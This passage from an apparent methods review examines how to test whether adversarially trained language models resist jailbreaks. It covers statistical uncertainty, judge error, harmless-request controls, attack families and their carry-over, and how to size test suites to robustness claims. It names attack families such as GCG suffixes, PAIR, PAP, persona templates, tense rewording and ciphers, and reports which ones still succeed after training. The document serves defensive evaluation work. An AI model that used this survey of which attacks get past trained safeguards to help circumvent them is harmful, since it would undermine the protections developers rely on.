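Even if all 40 attempts fail, the true success rate could be almost 9%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from zero to 8.8%.

*MIXAT* reports that plain requests, PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN never succeeded against the MixAT version of Zephyr on the first 40 behaviours. Their union rate on the larger set of 240 was 6.7%, which is consistent with that result because it lies within the smaller test's uncertainty interval. Dékány and colleagues call the 40 behaviours a good proxy for the full set. That is reasonable for ranking very different models, but 40 behaviours are too few to distinguish a rate of zero from 6.7%.

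A tester would need about 370 behaviours with no successful attacks to bring the upper confidence limit on the attack success rate below 1%. HarmBench has 300 text behaviours outside copyright, so a model that resisted the attacks on all of them would still have an upper limit of 1.2%.

The same caution applies to comparisons, such as the fall in the union from six behaviours to three when GCG prompts were added to MixAT's training. The 95% intervals are roughly 6–30% and 2–20%. A paired comparison is more sensitive because both models faced the same behaviours, but it is still inconclusive. Even if the second model failed only on behaviours where the first also failed, the two would differ on just three behaviours, and all three would favour the same model by chance about one time in four.

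These intervals reflect only the random choice of test behaviours. Attacks also involve chance, and rerunning them on the same model can change the union a lot. Three runs gave unions of 70%, 40% and 55% against the CAT version of Zephyr, and 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% against MixAT. The union varies most for models near the middle of the scale, so repeated runs matter more for them than for models that resist nearly everything or almost nothing.

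Randomness in training is a third source of variation. When Dékány and colleagues trained MixAT three times with different seeds, the success rate for the union of the attacks they reran was 12.5% every time, but GCG's rate ranged from 7.5% to 12.5% and PAIR's from zero to 7.5%. A difference of a few points between two training methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better if each was run only once.

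### Attempts and judges

Attacks in the same results table may get very different numbers of tries. In *MIXAT*, a plain request gets one try, PAP gets ten rewordings, and PAIR runs 20 parallel conversations of three steps each. Part of the gap between PAIR and plain requests could come from the extra tries. A fairer baseline would send the plain request as many times as the attack sends prompts, sampling the answers with some randomness.

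HarmBench always takes the model's most likely next token, so the same prompt gets the same answer every time. Dékány and colleagues instead sampled ten answers to each GCG prompt from the MixAT version of Llama 3, at several temperatures (higher temperatures make answers more random). The average success rate hardly changed with temperature, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful went up. Testers should report both rates and the number of answers sampled, because the second rate applies to users who can regenerate answers.

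Judge errors accumulate in the union. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, seven attacks with one answer each will produce at least one false success on about 13% of behaviours. For a robust model, these false successes could account for the whole union rate. But robust models also produce few claimed successes, so people can check all of them by hand, which for MixAT would mean six behaviours.

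Some judges instead count successful attacks as refusals, and adversarial training may make this worse. Models trained with R2D2, CAT or MixAT learn to begin with a refusal, but they might then carry out the request anyway. Mazeika and colleagues built a set of answers like this and found that a check for refusal phrases classified only 45.2% of them correctly. Llama Guard, a model that screens conversations for harmful content, classified 50.8% correctly, and their own classifier 95.7%.

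People also disagreed when Reš and colleagues had five of them score 1,104 answers from 0 to 10, half to harmful prompts and half to harmless ones. Their agreement was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers' judge model differed from the human consensus by 1.4 points on average, and they trust it only for shifts across many answers. They also optimised the defence to lower this judge's scores, so the final results may partly reflect its quirks.

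If two judges rank two models differently, the test does not show which is more robust. This is a practical problem, since the judges were more than 40 points apart on the past-tense results for R2D2. Reporting the union under each judge takes little extra work, because the model's answers already exist.

### Harmless requests as a control

A model that refuses everything has a union rate of zero, so a success rate needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests the model answers. R2D2 answers 33.6% of those in XSTest and 30% of the 40 simple ones that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote.

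To estimate roughly how much of R2D2's robustness this over-refusal could explain, suppose a model had Zephyr's weaknesses but refused two thirds of all prompts at random. Attacks that succeed 85–100% of the time on Zephyr would then succeed about 30% of the time. On R2D2, GCG never succeeded and PAP succeeded 65% of the time, so its refusals aren't random. It refuses short commands often and persuasive paragraphs much less often.

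The harmless figure can also distinguish between models that look equally robust. When Dékány and colleagues varied the share of rewritten prompts in MixAT's training, they produced five Zephyr models with union rates between 10% and 15%, a difference of two behaviours.

| Share of rewritten prompts in training | Union | XSTest harmless prompts answered | Second harmless set answered |
|---|---|---|---|
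| 30% | 10.0% | 41.2% | 85.0% |
| 40% | 12.5% | 59.2% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 97.5% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 86.4% | 97.5% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 93.6% | 97.5% |

By the union rate, the first model is the best of the five. It also refuses more than half of the harmless prompts in XSTest. (Other shares don't follow this neat trend, and each row is one trained model, so the table says little about the ideal share.)

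The last two columns also show why one set of harmless requests isn't enough. Four of the five models score about the same on the second set, but their XSTest scores range from 59% to 94%.

Combining safety and usefulness in a single score raises the weighting problem again. Reš and colleagues add a defence's gain in safety to its change in usefulness, both on the ten-point scale. Llama Guard gained 5.35 points of safety but lost 7.52 points of usefulness on harmless questions, for a score of −2.17. Their own method gained 2.17 and lost 0.27, for a score of 1.90. Llama Guard would score higher if a point of safety counted for more than about 2.3 points of usefulness. Reš and colleagues caution that Llama Guard's poor showing on harmless questions may reflect how they set it up. They also report the two measures separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

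Their harmless questions were short ones from the website Quora, unrelated to any attack. Such questions can catch a defence that breaks the model, but they can't catch a model that has become nervous about sensitive topics. A test of an adversarially trained model needs at least four kinds of harmless request:

- **Ordinary questions**, to detect general damage.
- **Requests that sound dangerous but aren't**, such as those in XSTest.
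- **Requests with the same grammar and topics as the harmful behaviours**, so that a model can't pass by refusing every command or every mention of chemistry.
- **Harmless requests in the attack's disguise**, with the same suffix, template or style of rewriting.

The last kind is the least common, and none of the published tests of R2D2 include it. It would show whether a model refuses because of the harmful request or because of the disguise. Refusing a disguise also affects more ordinary users in some attack families than in others. Few people add gibberish to a real question, so a model that rejects every optimised suffix inconveniences almost nobody. But many people set up a role-play or explain at length why they need something, and a model that refuses those forms would turn away ordinary users.

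Testers should score the answers to these requests for usefulness as well as checking for refusals, because a model can avoid refusing and still write nonsense. They also need enough requests to estimate the rate precisely. R2D2's 30% on the second set is 12 answers out of 40, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 47%, while XSTest's 250 harmless prompts give a margin of about six points either way.

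## Which attack families must a held-out suite include?

In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained three open chat models on harmful requests placed inside seven fixed wrappers, such as an academic or a fictional setting, then tested them on what they call 15 unseen attack families. Average attack success fell from 47.2% to 9.7% with one training method and to 12.4% with the other. But five of the 15 families are handwritten persona templates, and two of the seven training wrappers also give the model a persona. If persona templates count as one family, there are 11 families, one of which the training had covered. Testers need a rule for telling families apart before they can choose what to hold out.

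### Four ways to tell families apart

Testers can sort attacks by required access, search method, the form of the finished prompt, or measured carry-over, meaning how far training on one attack protects against another. Most published taxonomies don't use carry-over. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 attacks into six categories by whether they alter the request and how they produce the prompt. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the training weakness they exploit, such as competing objectives, and adds a category for mixtures.

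The four criteria often disagree:

| Pair of attacks | Access | Search | Form | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP and PAIR | Same (text replies) | Only PAIR uses the replies | Similar prose | Strong on Zephyr 7B, weak on Qwen2.5 32B |
| AutoDAN and human templates | AutoDAN needs more than text replies | Genetic algorithm; none | Similar | Alike after suffix training, far apart after PAP training |
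| Readable suffixes and GCG | Same | Similar | Prose; gibberish | Strong on five chat models |
| Tense rewording and PAP | Same | Neither uses replies | Short question; persuasive paragraph | Not measured directly |

AutoDAN is the hardest attack to assign to a family. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (Jiang, Rao et al., 2024) measured the form of prompts by their perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. On Vicuna 7B, successful GCG prompts averaged about 4,063, AutoDAN prompts 14 and PAIR prompts 9. AutoDAN therefore belongs with PAIR if attacks are grouped by form, but with GCG if they are grouped by the access they need to the target model. *JailbreakRadar* groups AutoDAN with GPTFuzz and puts the human-written templates that AutoDAN starts from in a separate category.

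Whether two attacks belong to the same family also depends on the defence. A filter that blocks improbable text would stop GCG but let through the readable suffixes of Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, so the two attacks count as separate families when testing that filter. They count as one family when testing adversarial training, because AutoDAN almost never worked on chat models that Fu and colleagues had trained on GCG suffixes.

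### Measuring carry-over

A transfer claim needs the fourth criterion, because carry-over is what the claim asserts. One simple measure compares the relative fall in success for a tested attack a with the fall for the training attack t:

c(t → a) = [1 − after(a) / before(a)] / [1 − after(t) / before(t)]

A value of 1 means that the training protected against *a* as well as against *t*, and 0 means that it gave no protection against *a*. The table gives this value for two versions of Zephyr-style 7B models from earlier experiments. The left column uses the *MIXAT* results and the right column uses the HarmBench results. Successes are counted differently in the two, so only large differences between the columns matter.

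| Attack tested | After training on PAP | After training on GCG (R2D2) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| TAP | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| PAIR | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Plain requests | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Human templates | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| GCG | 0.36 | 1 (training attack) |
| PAP | 1 (training attack) | 0.28 |

AutoDAN succeeds on 90% of behaviours against the untrained model, but either kind of training defeats it, so it is a poor choice for a held-out test. The plain requests are a control for general refusal.

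Dividing by the fall in the training attack's success rate also corrects for weak training. Calculated from the *MIXAT* results, carry-over from PAP to PAIR is 0.87 on Zephyr 7B, 0.71 on Llama 3 8B, 0.48 on Qwen2.5 14B and 0.12 on Qwen2.5 32B. Carry-over between the same two attacks can therefore be high on one model and low on another, though four models with one training run each are too few to establish a trend with size.

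Carry-over need not be symmetric either. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different mixtures of plain and disguised requests. Training on plain requests gives a carry-over of about 0.20 to disguised ones, and training on disguised requests gives 0.67 to plain ones. (Both training sets included harmless examples of the same kind.)

The same training can also reduce the success of similar attacks by very different amounts. One of Wu and colleagues' training methods cut the success rate of AIM, a persona template, against Mistral 7B from 94.5% to 12.5%. It cut the success rate of BetterDAN, another persona template, only from 89.5% to 74.0%. A tester who had tried only AIM would have wrongly concluded that the model resisted persona attacks.

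Testers should define attack families before they test a new model, by measuring how much resistance carries over between attacks in other models. If they define families by what the new model resists, every attack it resists joins the training family, and the test can never show transfer to another family.

With five families, a full measurement takes five training runs and 25 tests for each base model. Chen and colleagues tried a less demanding method, though their purpose was defence rather than classification.

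*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests a defense that adds a few example refusals to the prompt without changing the model. An attack called Skeleton Key succeeded 53.4% of the time on average against three models with no examples, and 42.5% with examples of refusing a different attack, ReNeLLM. Four examples of refusing the attack being used brought average success below 10%. By this measure, Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM are separate families, though the effect of examples in a prompt may not carry over to other attacks in the same way as the effect of training.

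For each type of jailbreak, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) averages the change that the jailbreak makes to a model's activations, then tests whether the resulting vector can be used to counter other types. This is quicker than retraining, but it measures whether attacks act alike on one model that has not been adversarially trained, which is only indirect evidence about what adversarial training would do.

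### What the other criteria are for

Which attack families a suite must include depends on the access attackers have to the model. A company that serves its model only through a chat window may reasonably leave out gradient attacks if it states the omission in its claim. A company that releases the parameters cannot reasonably leave them out, because attackers can then compute gradients themselves.

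The search method matters for strength because it determines whether a larger budget means more steps, more rewordings or more of a person's time. Attacks in the same group can also come from different search methods, since either a person or a machine can write a persona prompt. For this reason, *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorts dialogues from a human red-teaming challenge into seven families by mechanism, keeps automatic attacks as a separate dimension.

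Grouping attacks by form has the advantage that anyone can do it by reading the prompts, without training a model. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy of this general kind for an industry benchmark. It sorts single-turn attacks by mechanism into four families, eight categories and 17 narrower types, and a fixed rule assigns each attack to exactly one type. Outsiders can therefore check which categories a suite covers. The rule is less natural for combined attacks, such as a template with an optimised suffix, which belong in two places.

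A workable procedure is to group attacks by form and search method, then merge groups if robustness to one carried over to the other in earlier models, and split a group if robustness did not carry over among its attacks. Where no such results exist, two attacks should count as separate families, since testing an unnecessary family is less harmful than missing a weakness.

### How recent studies chose their attacks

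*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* has one of the most explicit selection procedures. It uses a small set of attacks to test many defences placed around a model, such as filters. To choose the set, it sorts 19 attacks into five groups by similarity and gives every attack in a group the same number of attempts per behaviour. It then runs the attacks on six models without added defences and picks the most effective. The rates below are percentages averaged over the six models.

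| Group | Attempts | Best attack in the group | Plain requests, same attempts | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes made on other models | 15 | 59.2 | 30.0 | Adaptive, DSN |
| Templates that dictate the style of the answer | 5 | 49.5 | 22.7 | Refusal suppression |
| Persona templates | 5 | 38.5 | 22.7 | None |
| Templates that disguise the request | 36 | 92.5 | 34.3 | SequentialBreak |
| Prompts written by a language model | 80 | 76.2 | 36.8 | ReNeLLM |

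The column for plain requests is a good feature. One of the suffix attacks, I-GCG, averaged 31.0%, hardly better than asking plainly 15 times.

However, choosing by average can exclude an attack that works better on a particular model. ReNeLLM beat TAP overall, but TAP did better on Claude Sonnet 4, with 17% against 12%. One representative per family may not be enough either. CASCADE kept two suffix attacks, Adaptive and DSN, whose results differed sharply by model. Adaptive, which is a fixed template with a suffix despite its name, succeeded on 2% of behaviours against Llama 2 and 100% against Llama 3. DSN succeeded on 97% against Llama 2 and 30% against Llama 3.

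CASCADE dropped the persona templates because they did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, probably because developers had trained those models against well-known personas. That is a fair reason to leave the templates out when testing those two models, but not when testing open ones. On Llama 3, the best persona template reached 59%, against 16% for plain requests. In Maple and colleagues' tests of eight open models, role-play and templates had the highest average rate of any category, 35.7%.

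For adversarially trained models, the bigger problem is that CASCADE picks the attacks that work best on undefended models. CASCADE acknowledges that this could miss attacks suited to a particular defence, but argues that picking attacks against each defence would look like cherry-picking. One way round both problems, suggested by the carry-over table, is to prefer attacks that kept working on earlier models after similar training. AutoDAN, for example, would win many comparisons on undefended models but reveal little about a trained one.

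Other recent suites vary widely in what they include:

| Suite | Attacks | Main gaps for a transfer claim |
|---|---|---|
| *CASCADE* (September 2026) | 19, reduced to 5 | Suffixes optimised on the tested model, several turns, people |
| Maple and colleagues (October 2026) | 12, identities withheld | Several turns, attacks that adapt to the model |
| Wu and colleagues (August 2026) | 15 fixed families, plus GCG and random search run on each model | Several turns, people |
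| Reš and colleagues (September 2026) | 22 types, all fixed | Attacks that adapt to the defence |
| *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (May 2026) | Plain requests, prefilled answers, GCG, AutoDAN | Rewriting attacks |

*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) tests a jailbreak detector trained without any jailbreak prompts. Its four tests are legitimate, but they include neither PAIR nor PAP, so a good average across them would not rule out the weakness that R2D2 had.

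Developers' documents have often relied on fixed prompts too. Nasr and colleagues cite 2025 documents from Meta's Llama team and xAI as examples of work that reuses known sets of jailbreak or injection prompts.

### Matching the suite to the claim

The suite should depend on the claim the developer wants to make. Four common claims, from narrowest to broadest, are "resists this attack on new requests", "resists suffix attacks", "resists single-turn text attacks" and "resists jailbreaks". Each claim requires all the tests for the one before it. The table shows the narrowest claim that requires each test, assuming a model of about 7 billion parameters and 100 behaviours.

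| Test | First needed for | What it catches that the others miss | Cheapest adequate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | This attack | Harmful answers that need no attack | As many sampled answers as the attack sends prompts |
| Training attack, larger budgets | This attack | Prompts that the training search was too short to find | New behaviours, three budgets, the largest ten times the training budget |
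| Other suffix attacks | Suffix attacks | Resistance to one algorithm, length or position only | GCG run on the model with short and long suffixes, one run at the front of the text, one with a different objective |
| Rewriting without feedback | Single-turn attacks | Dependence on the request's original words | PAP with several strategies per behaviour |
| Rewriting with feedback | Single-turn attacks | Wordings that work on this model in particular | PAIR run on the model, 60 prompts per behaviour |
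| Templates | Single-turn attacks | Requests left intact inside a misleading frame | A few dozen, including personas and some newly written |
| Simple rewording | Single-turn attacks | Dependence on grammar, with no disguise at all | 20 past- or future-tense versions per behaviour |
| Encodings and disguised tasks | Single-turn attacks | Requests that the model must first decode or reassemble | One cipher and one disguised task |
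| Automated conversations | Jailbreaks | Requests spread over several messages | One multi-turn attack with a stated limit on messages |
| Live human attacks | Jailbreaks | Changes of tactic that no script contains | One experienced person, 30 minutes on each of 50 behaviours |
| Adaptive attack | Jailbreaks | Weaknesses specific to this defence | A language-model attacker that receives a description of the training |

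The claim that a model **"resists this attack on new requests"** needs only the first two tests. Even these should include plain requests, because a trained model may comply more readily with an undisguised request. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on disguised requests carried out 20.8% of plain HarmBench requests, compared with 1.9% for the model trained only on plain ones.

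**"Resists suffix attacks."** Testing this claim requires varying the suffix's length and position as well as the algorithm. Fu and colleagues' length tests and Howe and colleagues' position tests both found weaknesses that a standard suffix would have missed. At 20 minutes per behaviour on an A100, the four GCG runs in the table take about 130 GPU-hours. Suffixes copied from another model take much less compute, but they can disprove the claim, not support it.

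To support the claim that a model "resists single-turn text attacks", the suite has to include every family that fits in one message. Rewriting needs at least three separate tests: PAIR, PAP and simple rewording. PAP broke R2D2 far more often than PAIR did in one set of tests, and far less often in another. Simple rewording needs its own test because a model can learn to resist requests wrapped in other text and still comply with reworded ones. One of Wu and colleagues' methods cut PAIR's success rate against Mistral 7B from 56.5% to 21.0%, but the rate for requests put into the future tense fell only from 22.5% to 18.0%.

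Human-written templates also vary more than machine-rewritten prompts. Jiang and colleagues counted 510 distinct tactics in 666 persona-style prompts and 162 in 400 PAIR prompts. A few dozen templates will still be a small sample.

Responses to encoded requests need careful judging. Wu and colleagues had two judges score the same undefended Qwen model on requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. The refusal rate was 10.2% according to one judge and 97.7% according to the other. Maple and colleagues dropped one attack from their analysis because their judge could not handle it. They also point out that a model may give a harmless answer because it failed to decode the request, which is not evidence of safety. A more capable successor might decode the request and comply.

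A model trained on rewrites or templates also needs suffix tests to support this claim. If the suite omits gradient attacks, the claim should cover only attackers who see nothing but the model's replies.

The unqualified claim that a model **"resists jailbreaks"** sets no limit on turns, tools or patience. Automated conversations are the least well supported of the three added tests, because Ha and colleagues found that single prompts could replace most successful conversations, but they are still worth running because the claim covers them. Human attackers are harder to replace. Against the defences that Li and colleagues tested, they succeeded several times as often as six automated attacks combined in two of three cases. Testing 50 behaviours for half an hour each takes one person 25 hours. Even if all 50 attempts fail, the upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 7%, so this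 test can reveal serious weaknesses but can't establish a very low rate.

Adaptive attacks belong at the lower levels too. A claim that a model resists suffix attacks is stronger if the model has been tested against a suffix attack designed for it. Reš and colleagues distinguish an attacker who doesn't know that a defence exists, one who knows its general type, and one who knows its exact rule and can optimise against it. Their experiments test only the first kind of attacker, and they claim no robustness against the last. A developer can attach the same qualification to any claim, for example "resists published suffix attacks run with default settings".

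### Example: a model trained on rewrites

Take the version of Zephyr 7B that Dékány and colleagues trained on PAP. For this model, the second claim becomes "resists rewriting attacks", and suffixes move into the held-out part of the suite. Suppose the tester decides beforehand that "resists" means a success rate below 10%, with the upper confidence limit also below 10%. The published rates, each from 40 behaviours, give the following results:

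| Claim | Published results | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Resists PAP on new requests | PAP 2.5%, plain requests 17.5% | Unproven |
| Resists rewriting attacks | TAP 5.0%, PAIR 15.0% | No |
| Resists single-turn text attacks | GCG 55.0%, human templates 57.5% | No |
| Resists jailbreaks | Not needed | No |

The sample is too small to support the first claim, because one success in 40 has an upper confidence limit of about 13%. Two successes in 100 would be enough, with an upper limit of about 7%. The tester would also have to run PAP at a larger budget and report that the model complies with plain requests more often than with persuasive ones. Otherwise, an accurate claim about PAP alone could mislead a customer who assumed that plain requests were easier for the model to refuse.

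PAIR's 15% success rate already contradicts the second claim, though with 40 behaviours the true rate could be as low as 6%. To be more certain, a tester would run PAIR on more behaviours and then add tense rewording, which nobody has tried on this model. The third claim is clearly false. Once GCG or the templates have succeeded on more than half of the behaviours, there is no reason to pay for human red teamers.

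Running the cheapest attacks first saves money when a robustness claim is false, because the tester can stop once an attack refutes it. Tense rewording takes 2,000 prompts for 100 behaviours, PAIR takes up to 6,000 plus an attacker model, and a GCG run takes about 33 GPU-hours. If the claim is true, the tester has to run every attack.

The model must also answer harmless requests written as persuasive rewrites. Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of their model, one trained only on harmful requests and one also trained on harmless requests disguised in the same ways. The two versions refused similar shares of harmless XSTest prompts, 10.0% and 8.8%, but on harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, the first refused 54.4% and the second 1.6%. Zephyr's low XSTest refusal rate after PAP training is therefore weak evidence of how it treats a user who explains at length why they need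 something. Markasserithodi and colleagues found that their own model, trained on rewrites that another model had discovered, also refused harmless requests, especially fiction and role-play, which many jailbreaks use as framings.

If the developer responds by adding templates to the training, the third claim still needs templates, but the tester must write new ones or hold out a different kind. For example, averaged over Wu and colleagues' three models, the method that most favoured safety reduced the success of the five persona templates by about 84% and of the other ten attacks by about 76%. The 76% figure is the relevant one for a transfer claim, though several of those ten attacks also use fictional settings like those in the training.

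### Completeness, leaks and cost

No list of attack families can be complete. Hu and colleagues' inpainting attack broke a model that had looked strong on the *MIXAT* suite, and the next such attack may fit none of the rows above. No finite suite can therefore prove that a model "resists jailbreaks". This is less of a problem for narrower claims that name the attacks. If a developer limits a claim to "tests with these eight families, at these budgets", a new attack cannot falsify it, and readers can judge how widely it applies.

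Carry-over experiments also can't settle whether attack families are distinct. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports nearly perfect detection of each of its four attack families when that family is held out. The detector may generalise well, or the four families, though each is named after a published attack, may be one family by the carry-over criterion. Only tests on attacks less similar to these four could show which explanation is right.

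Leaks are a more practical problem. Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train against open prompts and optimise against open judges, raising scores without improving robustness. They therefore withhold the attacks, the transformed prompts and the judge's configuration, and let authorised reviewers examine them. But this secrecy means readers can't tell whether an attack is held out for a given model, because they can't compare it with the training data or the attacks the developer already knew. Maple and colleagues' 264 starting requests also come from a public practice set, and all 12 attacks come from published or submitted work.

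In their results, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those models may be robust, may have failed to understand the prompts, or may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Testing harmless requests in the same wrappers would help to distinguish the last explanation from the others. The judge adds further uncertainty, because it flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a human-labelled set as unsafe. That rate can't hold across the whole benchmark, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of all answers under attack, so its errors must be more common on some kinds of answer than others.

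The third objection is that the full suite takes too many resources. The CASCADE experiments took about 2,200 GPU-hours, without any training or human attackers. A small laboratory can't run the full suite on every version of a model. It can run the less demanding tests on every version, save the GCG runs, human attacks and adaptive attack for the final one, and limit its claims to what its tests cover. Saving those tests for the end also means that nobody has tuned the model against them.

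A fixed suite is still worth having despite these objections. An attacker can always use the attacks in it, so if the judge is right,

union rate over the suite ≤ union rate over all attacks

The suite's attack success rate is a lower bound on how often the model can be broken, so a high rate shows that the model is vulnerable, whatever the suite leaves out. A low rate shows only that these attacks usually failed. Developers can also use fixed prompts to check that a new version hasn't reopened an old weakness, and two laboratories can use them to run the same test. Using known attacks is a problem only when a developer cites the result as evidence that the model's robustness transfers to new ones.
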